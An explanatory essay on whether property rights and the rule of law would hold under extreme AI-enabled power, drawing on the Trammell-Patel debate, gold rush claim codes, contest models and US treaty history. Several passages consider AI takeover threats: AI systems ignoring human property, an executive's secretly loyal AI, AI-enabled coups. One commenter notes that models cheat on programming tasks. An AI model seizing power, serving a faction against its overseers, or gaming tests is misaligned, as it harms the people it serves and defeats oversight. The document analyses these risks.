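# Whether property rights and the rule of law would survive extreme differences in AI-enabled power

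## The question and the terms it needs

Property rights are claims to things that other people respect or are made to respect. In a modern state, the government does most of the enforcing. A registry records who owns a house, a court settles disputes over it, and the police remove a stranger who moves in. Under the rule of law, the people who run these institutions must obey the law too. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how much of this rests on agreement and how much on force. AI makes the disagreement matter in practice. If machines come to do nearly all the work that people do, including soldiering and policing, whoever commands the machines may have little to fear from anyone else, and it is unclear what a deed or a share certificate would then be worth.

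### The dispute over who will own the future

On 29 December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about wealth in a fully automated economy. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, wealth concentrates from one generation to the next. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines have always needed workers. A worker with two hammers gains little from a third, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on each unit fell and wages rose. Under full automation, they argue, robots stay useful however many there are because they don't need workers, and the share of income that goes to their owners rises towards 100%.

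Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They estimate that if, after automation, everyone paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, the figure for income would settle at perhaps 0.95. The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. In practice the rich save more and can get into investments that small savers cannot, so the gap would keep widening until nearly everything belonged to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. As a remedy, they favour a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital.

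Scott Alexander had already discussed a version of this idea in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In his version, once AI does all the work and gives everyone about equally good investment advice, existing fortunes grow at the same rate, so the ranking of people by wealth does not change.

All of this presupposes that a share still gets its holder something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, asked why anybody treated titles under human law as laws of physics, and compared them to a card reading "I OWN YOU" that someone waves at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that ownership had certainly not been robust to changes of this size in the past. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both of them in *Dos Capital* (2026) and goes through the essay's assumptions one at a time.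 Some of them Trammell and Patel state: machines substitute for all labour, returns on capital stay high, AI helps to lock in a more stable world, and governments do little to redistribute. Others, he thinks, they leave unsaid:

- The universe goes on supporting human beings.
- Humans remain the main holders of capital.
- Humans can still make sensible investment decisions when machines outthink them.
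- Everyone respects private property indefinitely and at any scale, up to whole galaxies.

A tax on capital requires the further assumption that there is a working human government whose taxes people actually pay. If all the assumptions hold, the conclusion follows by what Mowshowitz calls "basic math".

Trammell and Patel were more careful than some of the replies allow. They say they aim to explore what follows if Piketty's model holds and AI brings capital-driven growth. They take no position on whether human property rights survive, and they warn against assuming that democracy will. Patel later complained that people had misunderstood him, and stressed that he was worried about inequality itself. When he announced the essay, however, he forecast that full automation "will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality" without adding any condition about ownership.

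Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling elite with a robotic army could put down revolts without any popular support. But they argue that "real power" can come from being needed for production or from being able to destroy, and that the ability to destroy may stay widespread after workers are no longer needed. They give the example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him a hundred thousand dollars a year. They write that the law forbids this for political reasons, not technological ones. One commenter on the essay points out that an engineered virus endangers people far more than it endangers a state that runs on machines, and that a state facing such threats has a motive to want fewer people around.

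Trammell and Patel suppose that the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy would be to keep power widely spread; otherwise the state might as well own all the capital and share out the proceeds. Their critics think that property lasts only where power is already spread. If both are right, private property and widely spread power depend on each other, so neither can be relied on to preserve the other if it starts to fail.

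### Four terms

A *property right* is a claim to use a thing, keep others from using it and transfer it, which others respect in practice or are made to respect. The owner of a bicycle may ride it, lock it and sell it. If a thief takes it, she still has her legal claim, but the claim does nothing for her unless somebody gets the bicycle back. This is why the definition requires that the claim be respected or enforced in practice. Everyone in the dispute agrees that records of ownership could survive.

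The *rule of law* is a condition in which known, general rules bind everyone, including those who command force. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave one of the standard accounts in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Rules must be general, public, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable. They must not punish conduct that was lawful at the time, and officials must follow the rules they have announced. That last requirement separates the rule of law from rule *by* law, in which a government enforces rules on its subjects but breaks them when it likes. For example, a mayor who parks in front of a fire hydrant has to pay the fine under the rule of law, but under rule by law can tear up the ticket while everyone else still has to pay.

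Plenty of property can exist under rule by law. A shopkeeper may well get a court to evict a squatter, unless the squatter is related to the ruler. The rule of law can also exist with little protection for property, since Fuller's requirements concern the form of rules and leave their content mostly open. A general, published tax that took nine tenths of every fortune could meet all of those requirements.

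*Expropriation* means taking property without the owner's consent and without full compensation, whether or not a law permits it. A council that takes a strip of someone's garden for a road and pays its full value has made a compulsory purchase. If it pays half, it has expropriated the difference. People usually distinguish taxes from expropriation because taxes fall on everyone by general rule and pay for things that taxpayers share, but a heavy enough wealth tax leaves an owner in about the same position as seizure would. Mowshowitz calls aggressive wealth taxation "the central 'nice' case of not respecting private property".

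*Extreme asymmetry* is a difference in force so great that the weaker side can neither win nor cause losses that matter to the stronger. Most inequalities of power fall well short of that. A tenant is weaker than a landlord, but she can withhold the rent, complain to the council or make the eviction slow and expensive. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the extreme case with a man who takes eggs from a hen. The hen cannot stop him, and his neighbours don't consider him a thief.

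### The argument in steps

The most direct case against the survival of present-day titles is Simon Lermen's *On owning galaxies* (2026), a short polemic aimed at people who expect their shares in AI companies to buy them moons. Lermen does not number the steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Force upholds property. Behind every title stands an owner, a state or some other organisation with the power to defend it.
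2. A party stronger than all the others combined obeys the rules of property only if it wants to.
3. AI could create such a party, or become one.
4. So existing titles would last only at that party's pleasure.

In Lermen's first example, the Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. In the second, a chief executive who had secretly built an AI loyal to himself would be unlikely to step down just because the board pointed out its legal right to remove him.

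The first premise is the least controversial if it is read modestly, as claiming only that force must settle the cases in which somebody refuses to comply. Most people leave their neighbours' bicycles alone out of habit or decency, without thinking about the police. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws the usual contrast between life inside a country, where a government enforces contracts and protects property, and the anarchy between countries. The third premise is a demanding forecast, since no state today is "stronger than all the others combined". But it has serious defenders. Trammell and Patel themselves cite the possibility that the country which attracts the most capital could outgrow the rest of the world put together, and then threaten anyone who tried to sanction it.

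Lermen's argument depends mainly on its second premise, which is ambiguous. The United States government can already overpower any household in Ohio, yet it generally pays when it takes a farm for a road. This may be because the government is made up of many people and is strong only while they cooperate, or because it gains more from a country of secure owners than it would from looting them. In either case, it obeys the law because disobeying would leave it worse off. "Only if it wants to" can therefore mean that nothing but goodwill protects the weak, or merely that the strong consider the consequences for themselves, as everyone does. Lermen's conclusion is alarming only if the phrase has the first meaning.

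Five things might make the milder one true:

- **The cost of fighting.** Even a side that is sure to win may lose more than the prize is worth.
- **Joint resistance.** Citizens who act together can make a country ungovernable.
- **Refusal.** Soldiers and officials can decline to carry out an order.
- **Usefulness.** Owners who work, invest and pay taxes may be worth more to the strong with their property than without it.
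- **Fear of the precedent.** A party that robs one neighbour may frighten others whom it needs, or may be next itself.

Extreme asymmetry by definition removes two restraints on the strong party, the harm it would suffer in a fight and joint resistance. The other three do not depend on the victims' strength. Refusal comes from people inside the strong party, and usefulness and precedent come from its own interests. All three could survive total military superiority, as long as the strong party still needed other people.

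Some people expect present institutions to hold. In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a conversation about a paper of the same name, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and his co-author take as their "null hypothesis" that free markets and democratic government already contain most of the answers for the far future. They argue that most of the standard arguments for both still hold once AI is very capable. They may be right, but a dominant party has reason to care that markets serve people well only if it cares about those people or profits from their trade.

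A strong party might also leave others' property alone because somebody built it to. Lermen argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth it found. Scott Alexander replies under Lermen's post that companies are not trying to build that kind of AI. They train models to follow a specification, a document describing how the model should behave, and he guesses that it will still include instructions to serve users well, obey national law and defer to a corporate board. AI that obeyed such a document could keep today's economy more or less intact, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace it. Another commenter objects that current models cheat on programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed their instructions. Even if future models do, the board in Alexander's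 scenario can amend the instructions. Property titles would then last only as long as whoever controls the amendments allows, as in step four, except that a committee would decide instead of a machine.

People who depend on someone else's goodwill can still live well. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander calls rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance. He adds, half joking, that even under oligarchs nobody need worry, because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate. Someone given a moon this way would be very comfortable, but whether he owned it would depend on whether he could keep it if the donor's heirs wanted it back.

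### Who the strong party might be

Lermen writes mainly about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. But the argument applies to any sufficiently powerful party, and the restraints work differently for a government, a small group, a company and the AI systems.

A government already has the largest lawful claim on force, and it also protects everyone else's property. Today it needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and a robotic army would reduce that need. A government has less need than anyone to break the law because it can change the law, so owners might lose their holdings through statutes and taxes. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if voters keep control in a very unequal world. If voters lose control, he expects whoever actually holds it to decide.

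A small group would have fewer people to satisfy and fewer who might refuse to cooperate. It could arise inside a state or a firm, for instance through an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people seize power illegally and rely on AI instead of human supporters. The group might well keep something like property, if only to stop its members fighting over their gains. But it would have no obvious reason to divide those gains according to current shareholdings, since some of the largest shareholders would not be members. Alexander partly disagrees, because he thinks no executive could take over without the support of much of existing business and government, and that people from those backgrounds might keep using money for familiar reasons.

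A company is an odder case because it is created by law. Its charter, shares and directors' powers depend on courts upholding them, so it has a stake in the legal order that a junta lacks. That stake lasts only while the company has no other way to make people obey it. Alexander stresses how many insiders a rogue executive would have to deceive or replace. A commenter under the same post replies that the company as a whole might turn its AI against everybody else, in which case the insiders would have no betrayal to report.

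AI systems are the hardest case to reason about because they may need law but not humans. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt expects AI agents to become subjects of law, then users of contracts and courts, and eventually makers and enforcers of legal rules. He thinks their powers of information and enforcement will both strengthen and undermine institutions built on the rule of law. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi hopes that AIs with property would leave ours alone for fear that theirs would be taken next. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could respect one another's property rights while ignoring ours. They ask the reader to imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. We can predict that the mice will not be in charge for long, even though we cannot predict when the human residents would stop obeying.

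The comparison to a city of mice is a good one, but it leaves out a familiar way that powerless owners keep their property. An infant heiress cannot defend her fortune any better than a mouse could, yet she usually keeps it because trustees hold it for her, courts watch the trustees, and nobody involved is strong enough to ignore all the others. But in the city of mice, everyone able to enforce the law would gain by dropping it.

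## How the ability to fight settles who owns what

In a country with working courts, it is hard to tell how much property rights depend on force, because the police protect weak owners as well as strong ones. Isolating the effect of force requires a case where people divided up something valuable before any government could do it for them. The economist John Umbeck found such a case in the California gold rush of 1848. The miners were about equally strong, so his evidence has to be read alongside simple models of fighting, which show how much changes when one side is much stronger.

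### Miners, guns and claims

In *The California Gold Rush*, Umbeck (1977) treats the power to exclude others as the core of ownership, since a man who cannot keep rivals off his land has nothing to sell. Suppose ten men can dig a total of $200 of gold a day from a gulch, extra men add nothing to that total, and anyone can earn $8 a day elsewhere. If no one can be kept out, men will keep coming until there are twenty-five of them making $8 each, and they are then no better off than if the gulch had held no gold. An agreement about who may dig there would save the $120 a day that the first ten made above ordinary wages. Umbeck assumes that the cost of negotiating and enforcing such an agreement rises more slowly than the value of the land, so people make agreements once the land is valuable enough.

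That explains why there should be property at all, but not who gets what. Umbeck argues in *Might Makes Rights* (1981) that nobody will keep to an agreement that gives him less than he could take and hold by force. The first division of property therefore follows each person's ability to exclude the others. If the miners are all about equally good at fighting, each should end up with land of about the same value, which means small claims on rich ground and larger ones on poor ground. Each man would keep enlarging his claim until the mining time he lost was worth more than the extra ground. If everyone can foresee where that point lies, they can write it into a rule without fighting.

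California suited the test unusually well. Colonel Richard Mason, the American military governor, abolished Mexican mining law less than three weeks after the discovery of gold and put nothing in its place. Miners on public land were trespassers until Congress legalised mining there in 1866. Mason could not have enforced a law anyway. His soldiers earned $7 a month and deserted for the gold fields. Their number fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 in 1848, though partly because he discharged some when the war with Mexico ended. Nearly every miner carried a gun. Yet when Mason toured the mines in July 1848, he found very little crime.

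In that first year there was plenty of room, and a man who disliked his neighbours could move upstream. Then many more people arrived, and by the end of 1849 California had about 107,000. Miners began to call meetings, often after a quarrel over a boundary, to vote on rules for a district a few miles across. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these codes, from about 40% of the roughly 500 districts. Almost all of them limited the size of a claim and the number of claims one man could hold, and set conditions for keeping a claim. In every case the miners decided by majority vote. Umbeck thinks the vote was a substitute for fighting, since among equally armed men the larger side would have won.

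The permitted sizes varied enormously. The examples below come from Umbeck and from the economist Mark Kanazawa, who compared 64 codes in *Efficiency and/or Fairness?*

| District | Date | Largest claim, in feet | Square feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Camp | September 1850 | 20 × 20 | 400 |
| Gold Mountain | December 1850 | 30 × 40 | 1,200 |
| Kentucky Hill | 1851 | 60 × 60 | 3,600 |
| Jefferson Hill | 1851 | 80 × 80 | 6,400 |
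| Poverty Hill | 1851 | 100 × 100 | 10,000 |
| Kelsey, newly found ravines | 1856 | 100 × 50 | 5,000 |
| Kelsey, ground already worked | 1856 | 150 × 60 | 9,000 |

The two figures for Kelsey fit Umbeck's theory, because ground that others had already dug over was presumably poorer. A remark from 1849 by the miner Felix Wierzbicki, quoted by the legal historian Andrea McDowell in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (2012), also fits. He wrote that miners left one another between four and ten feet, depending on how many of them there were and how rich the digging was. But the jump in claim sizes between 1850 and 1851 has another explanation. In the spring of 1851, as Kanazawa shows from newspaper reports, miners took up the long tom, a twelve-foot trough with running water. It let a team wash far more dirt, so miners would have wanted larger claims regardless of how well they could fight.

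The evidence fits Umbeck's theory best where the numbers on each side changed. On one river bar, the first arrivals took large claims. Men without claims later came to outnumber them, called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to forty feet. A miner who was there wrote that the holders were "powerless to resist". John Sutter, who was building the mill where the gold was found, at first asked miners for up to half of what they found. He later lowered this to a third, and lost even that in the summer of 1848, when a party from Oregon refused to pay. Sutter had owned 12,000 cattle before the rush, but miners took almost everything he had, and he died poor.

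### What the critics found

In *Order Without Law?* (2004), the economists Karen Clay and Gavin Wright deny that the codes made anyone's claim secure. They describe miners racing for a small number of very rich deposits and writing codes as much for claim-jumpers as for claim-holders. A jumper took over a claim whose holder had broken the rules, for instance by leaving it idle for more than five days. This was lawful, and in *Gold Rush Legacy* (2012) Clay and Wright call it the most common way to get a claim. Of the 52 codes from 1850 to 1852 that they examined, 42 required holders to work their claims but only 4 defined abandonment, which left much to dispute in court. They also object to Umbeck calling the codes contracts, because a code bound newcomers who had never agreed to it. McDowell repeats their complaint that two thirds of Umbeck's codes, including the one from Kelsey, date from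 after the gold rush itself.

Men without claims could generally vote at the meetings, so Clay and Wright think the early arrivals had to leave them a way to get claims. This supports Umbeck's argument more than it weakens it. The latecomers had guns as well as votes, and a rule that lets a man keep his ground only while he uses it is about what we would expect when many armed men are waiting for a place. But Clay and Wright do refute the idea that a rough balance of force gives owners the security of a modern freehold. The miners' rules gave them an orderly way to replace one holder with another.

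Kanazawa used Clay and Wright's collection of mining codes, with a few additions, but left out camps that mined only quartz, where the gold is locked in rock. Among the remaining codes up to early 1852, he found just one with a work requirement. Clay and Wright can reply that miners often didn't write down rules that everybody already knew. Kanazawa also shows that equal claims did not have to mean equal holdings, since 22 of the 46 codes that give a claim size let a man buy as many further claims as he liked. The balance of force may have determined the initial holdings, which trade could then change.

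Miners obeyed the codes even though there was nobody to make them. In *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions in the California Gold Fields* (2001), the economists Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson attribute this to culture. They argue that shared ideas about equality, individualism and reward for work supplied *focal points*, arrangements that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on them. In *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines*, McDowell disagrees, concluding from eyewitness accounts that a miner kept off another man's claim because he could reasonably predict that the man would defend it. Obeying the code kept both of them out of a damaging confrontation. When miners disagreed about what the code required, they went to arbitrators and accepted the decision without anyone having to enforce it.

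McDowell's later work weakens the cultural explanation further. She describes gold rushes in Brazil, Benin and Papua New Guinea in which people who knew nothing of California also worked small claims, which they could often keep only while they used them, and mostly avoided violence against their own group. She also objects to Umbeck's calculation because it counts the mining hours lost to fighting but not the risk of death. And American miners hardly ever fought one another over claims. Umbeck would expect that, since the miners in his theory foresee the result of a fight and settle without one. But this also makes his theory hard to refute, because one can describe almost any peaceful division as the result everyone expected from a fight.

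Cases where the two sides were plainly unequal are a better test, and they favour Umbeck. American miners collectively drove Indians, Spanish speakers and Chinese from the diggings, and individual Americans stole their claims. This is what one would predict if the system rested on the expectation that a man would fight back and that his friends would help him. McDowell calls it an "aberration" in an otherwise open system, which it would be if the system rested on a belief in equal rights for all diggers. Prejudice mattered too, but it is difficult to separate from force because it determined whose friends would come to help.

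### The bargain behind a peaceful division

To see what happens as people become less equal, economists use a *contest function*, a formula that turns the forces of two sides into each side's chance of winning. Gordon Tullock used a common version to study lobbying, and Jack Hirshleifer applied it to war:

p = R^m / (R^m + 1)

Here p is the stronger side's chance of winning, R is the ratio of its force to the other side's, and m measures how decisive superior force is. With equal forces, R is 1 and p is one half, whatever m is. A side with twice the force wins two times in three if m is 1, and sixteen times in seventeen if m is 4. The value of m would be low for guerrilla fighting in mountains, where numbers matter less, and high for a tank battle on an open plain.

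Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the stronger side would win a fight for it with probability p. By fighting, the stronger side can expect 100p minus its cost of fighting. It will reject any settlement that gives it less, so the owner can keep at most the rest.

| Ratio of forces (R) | Decisiveness (m) | Cost to the stronger side | Its chance of winning (p) | The least it accepts | The most the owner keeps |
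|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 50% | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 67% | 47 | 53 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 94% | 74 | 26 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 98 | 2 |
| 99 | 1 | 60 | 99% | 39 | 61 |

Suppose an owner and a challenger of equal strength dispute property worth 100, and the challenger would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. The challenger can expect a net 30 from a fight, so the owner can keep up to 70, though he may have to settle for less. If the owner would also lose 20 by fighting, he too can expect only 30 and would rather accept 31 than fight. Where they settle between 30 and 70 depends on how well they bargain, on custom and on who already has possession. If the challenger instead has a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1 by fighting, the owner can keep at most 2. Half of that comes from the owner's 1% chance of winning, and the other half from the loss he would inflict by resisting.

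In the last row the odds are still 99 to 1, but the stronger side would lose 60 by fighting, perhaps because the fight would wreck much of what it wanted to take. The owner can now keep up to 61. Near-certain defeat ruins the owner only if the stronger side would also lose little by fighting, so lopsided odds alone do not amount to extreme asymmetry.

In this model both sides always do better by settling, because a fight wastes something, but in practice people do not always settle. *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence* (Clay 2005) reports that during California's squatter wars of the 1850s and 1860s, people rarely used contracts to reduce the damage from uncertain property rights, even though contracts were available and enforceable. A standard explanation for fights of this kind is that the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a fight would cost each side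 20, and each side believes it has an 80% chance of winning. Each expects to gain 60 by fighting, so each will insist on at least 60 to settle, and together those demands exceed the prize.

The model also applies to existing property titles. In *Constitutional Contract*, the economist James Buchanan set out to derive property and law from self-interest without assuming that people start as equals. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he argues that the rights people will widely accept depend on their "renegotiation expectations", meaning roughly what they would expect to get if everyone bargained again from scratch. Those expectations depend on how people differ, or think they differ. An owner may hold 70 under a settlement made when the two sides were equally strong. If the odds shift to 99 to 1 against the owner and little would be lost in fighting, the other side could get 98 by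 reopening the settlement, compared with the 30 it has now.

### The paradox of power

The discussion so far has treated each side's forces as fixed, but people can choose how much to put into fighting. In Hirshleifer's model, two sides each divide their resources between producing and fighting, and the contest function determines how they share everything they have produced. He found that the poorer side often gains on the richer one, and called this the paradox of power. The poorer side gives up less production than the richer side when it moves resources into fighting, and it is fighting for a share of its rival's larger output.

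In the simplest version, where m is 1, suppose one side starts with 100 and the other with 50. Each does best to spend 37.5 on fighting, which is three quarters of what the poorer side has but only three eighths of what the richer side has. That leaves 75 between them for production, and since they fight equally hard, each gets half, or 37.5. The poorer side ends up with as much as the richer one, but both are worse off than if neither had armed.

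With m at 1, the poorer side catches up like this as long as the richer side starts with no more than three times as much. Even if the poorer side starts with 1 unit against 99, it ends up with more than it had. The richer side spends 9 units on fighting and produces 90, while the poorer side spends its single unit on fighting and wins a tenth of the 90, or 9 units.

This is encouraging for the weak, but it depends heavily on m. If m is 4 and the richer side again starts with 99 against the poorer side's 1, the richer side needs to put only about 3.3 into fighting. The poorer side still puts in everything it has and ends up with about 0.8, less than it started with.

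Better weapons can also defeat the paradox when both sides are equally rich. Suppose each side has 50, m is still 1, and each unit one side spends on fighting yields a hundred times as much force as a unit spent by the other. The side with the worse weapons then spends about 45.5 on fighting, and the better-armed side only about 4.5. Together they produce 50, of which the better-armed side takes about 45.5. The other side gets one eleventh of the product, despite spending ten times as much on fighting.

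Poverty can prevent the extra effort, since people who need almost everything they have to stay alive cannot put three quarters of it into fighting. The model also assumes that the two sides keep sharing what they produce, but a party able to destroy its rival has no need to share.

### Owner fights, intruder yields

Many animals leave one another's territories alone without any police. The British biologist John Maynard Smith explained how this could happen with a game in which two animals of equal strength compete for something. A hawk fights until it wins or is too badly hurt to go on, while a dove makes threats but retreats if attacked. Suppose the winner of a fight gains 100 and the loser loses 300. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each loses 100 on average. A dove in a population of hawks does better than they do, because it retreats and loses nothing, but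 a hawk in a population of doves takes everything it wants.

Maynard Smith then added a third strategy, bourgeois, which plays hawk if it arrived first and dove if it did not. Once everyone does this, an intruder that attacks can expect to lose 100 instead of getting 0 by retreating, and an owner that retreats gives up 100. The rule is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each animal follows it because breaking it would leave that animal worse off, given what the others will do. McDowell's miners were in much the same position.

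The game does not favour owners as such, since the opposite rule, in which intruders fight and owners leave, is just as stable. Maynard Smith pointed to a Mexican spider that may follow this opposite rule. A spider driven from its hiding place may dart into a neighbour's, and the neighbour runs off to find another. Either rule works only if both parties know who the owner is. *Property Rights and Violence* (Petach, 2025) reports that in the American West, more people died violently where fences cost more, while fence prices made no difference to deaths from infectious disease.

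The bourgeois rule fails when the intruder is strong enough. An intruder that wins with probability p gains 100p − 300(1 − p) on average by attacking an owner who fights. This is positive when p is above three quarters, which with m at 1 means the intruder is more than three times as strong as the owner. In general, attacking is worthwhile when R^m is greater than the harm from losing divided by the value of the prize. The rule therefore protects things of low value much better than things of high value. If a bicycle is worth 100 and a serious wound is as bad as losing 100,000, then with m at 1 a thief would need to be more than a thousand times as strong as the owner for a fight over it to be worthwhile.

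An intruder who is sure to win doesn't risk the injury of losing, so attacking gains it the full 100. Fighting would certainly injure the owner and save nothing, so if both know who would win, the owner leaves without a fight. The rule "the stronger takes and the weaker yields" is then as self-enforcing and peaceful as the bourgeois rule. Mason's report of very little crime in the mines would fit either rule, which is another reason why the treatment of weaker groups is better evidence of what held the system together. The owner's remaining protection in this model is whatever the intruder must use up to win. If that is worth more than 100, the intruder will still stay away.

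### What the models leave out

These models assume that the parties meet, or share their product, only once and that nobody else is involved. Real neighbours meet again, and an owner who gives up part of his holding to avoid a fight may have to do so repeatedly. In the first row of the table, the owner hands over 30 and keeps 70. Suppose the other side spends its gains on weapons that double its force before each new demand. If a fight still costs it 20, the owner is left with 43 after the second demand, 29 after the third and 23 after the fourth. The demands shrink as his holding approaches 20, because what he has left is then worth no more than the cost of fighting for it. If winning cost the stronger side only 1, the demands would continue until he had about 1. An owner who foresaw this, and whose own cost of fighting was also 20, would do better to fight at the start, when he could still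 expect 30. Peace between unequal parties is more likely to last if the stronger one can credibly promise not to make further demands.

Lasting relations can also protect an owner, because the people around him have to live with whoever takes his property. McDowell draws on the anthropologist David Cleary, who spent two years among gold miners in the Brazilian Amazon in the 1980s and found that even rich and unscrupulous men very rarely seized a claim that someone was working. Cleary suggests that the victim's friends and relatives would have come after the thief, and so might the police. Labourers would have refused to work for him, stores to give him credit, and neighbours to lend him fuel or spare parts. McDowell cautions that nobody can verify these explanations, but they would explain why newcomers, who needed help from everyone, were especially careful not to cause trouble.

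Friends who fight on the owner's side change the ratio of forces. Against an intruder ten times as strong as the owner, nine neighbours as strong as he is would make the sides equal. If the intruder were a thousand times as strong, the same nine would leave the owner's side outmatched by a hundred to one, with about one chance in a hundred of winning when m is 1. Refusing the taker credit or labour does not depend on force in this way. It makes the claim less worth taking, as does a bad reputation if it loses the taker later deals. But refusal works only on someone who needs what the others are refusing. Some Brazilian landowners tried to keep independent miners off their land altogether, and they needed gunmen to do it. A landowner with enough gunmen, and his own store to supply them, would have had little reason to care whether the neighbours would lend him fuel.

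## What stronger societies took from weaker ones

If force settles who owns what, a society that becomes much stronger than its neighbours should end up with much of their property. It should get most of that property without a battle, because the neighbours can see that they would lose. The history of North America is a long test of this prediction. In 1783 the United States was a poor country with a tiny army, and it soon accepted that it would have to buy land from the Native American nations to its west. A century later it had nearly all of that land, most of it by treaty.

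### Raid or trade

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, ask why dealings between Native Americans and settlers began fairly peacefully and then turned into decades of war. Their answer builds on Umbeck's account of the gold fields, but includes losses from the process of bargaining as well as from fighting. Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, explains that a deal is possible when the two sides' combined gains from negotiating are greater than zero, because the side that gains more can then compensate the other. If both value the land equally, whatever one wins the other loses, so the land's value cancels out of the sum. They should then trade whenever their combined losses from fighting would exceed those from the process of negotiating.

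Suppose some land is worth 100 both to the settlers and to the tribe living on it, and a fight would cost the tribe 20.

| Situation | Settlers' chance of winning | Cost of a fight to the settlers | Cost of negotiating, each side | Most the settlers will pay | Least the tribe will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers fight for themselves | 80% | 20 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Settlers grow stronger | 95% | 20 | 5 | 20 | Nothing |
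| Taxpayers elsewhere fund an army | 80% | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| The same, with ownership unclear | 80% | 0 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

In the first row, the settlers expect a net 60 from fighting and the tribe expects nothing, so any price between 5 and 35 suits both. In the second, the tribe would lose 15 on average by fighting, so it would rather leave without payment than fight. Superior force therefore lowers the price of land without making war more likely. In the third row, the settlers can fight at someone else's expense, which gives them less reason to pay. If negotiating also becomes harder, as in the last row, no price suits both sides and they fight, even though buying would have been better for the country as a whole, including its taxpayers.

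Anderson and McChesney compared this with counts of treaties and battles. From 1790 to 1840 treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade, according to a summary by the journalist John Tierney that appears in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties. After the Civil War the number of battles soared and treaties stopped.

They explain the change partly by the difficulty of bargaining. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the eastern nations mostly farmed, and other tribes respected their boundaries. The Plains nations followed the bison and found it harder to enforce claims to particular land. They also point to the standing army. Militiamen had farms to get back to, whereas professional soldiers gain personally from war, "even if fighting is a negative-sum act for the population as a whole",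 according to a passage from the paper quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. Anderson later added the officials behind the soldiers, "whose career and budgets were advanced by fighting wars". Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, notes that the same book also gives some weight to better communications, which let the government coordinate its attacks.

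The claim about the army is the weaker of the two. Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s and the Independent Institute dates it to 1865, but the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the peaceful period earlier, at about 1830. Regular soldiers had existed all along, and they fought a long war against the Seminoles in Florida from 1835. The army also shrank by about half in the decade after 1867, when the Plains wars were at their height, though it stayed larger than it had been before the Civil War. It arrived on the Plains just as settlers were meeting the nations with which bargaining should be hardest under the model, so the two causes cannot be separated using the counts. Many officers were also less eager for war than the theory implies. According to the Hoover Institution, they more often blamed reckless settlers for causing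 massacres.

Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations in 1871, by which time the United States had ratified about 368 treaties with them, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. The House of Representatives disliked paying for treaties that only the Senate could approve. The change was partly one of labels, since the government went on acquiring land through statutes and presidential orders.

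Benson applies the same model to wars among the Plains nations. Horses spread slowly, and the tribes that got them first gained an advantage over their neighbours in hunting and fighting. The Apache were among the first, and they copied Spanish armour by protecting themselves and their horses with about six layers of buffalo leather. Horses made buffalo country much more valuable to the tribes that had them, which gave those tribes more reason to take hunting grounds as well as more power to do so.

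### Fewer battles, worse terms

Counting treaties and battles shows how land changed hands but not on what terms. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, the law professor Eric Kades accepts that the United States took few acres of Native American land by direct force, but he argues that its methods can't be sorted into raid or trade. American negotiators bluffed, bribed chiefs, committed fraud, displayed their strength and threatened war. Kades argues that they chose whatever mixture got the land most cheaply. They avoided fighting because it was expensive, and George Washington told Congress before 1790 that buying the land would cost less than seizing it. A war in 1676 had destroyed or damaged more than half the towns of Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men, and in 1790 and 1791 the northern nations crushed two American expeditions.

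The law helped keep down the price of tribal land. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the United States could acquire land from the tribes, so private buyers could not bid against the government. The Independent Institute reports that the government had paid some $800 million by the twentieth century, which is roughly forty cents an acre averaged over the contiguous states. From 1820, the government charged its own settlers at least $1.25 an acre.

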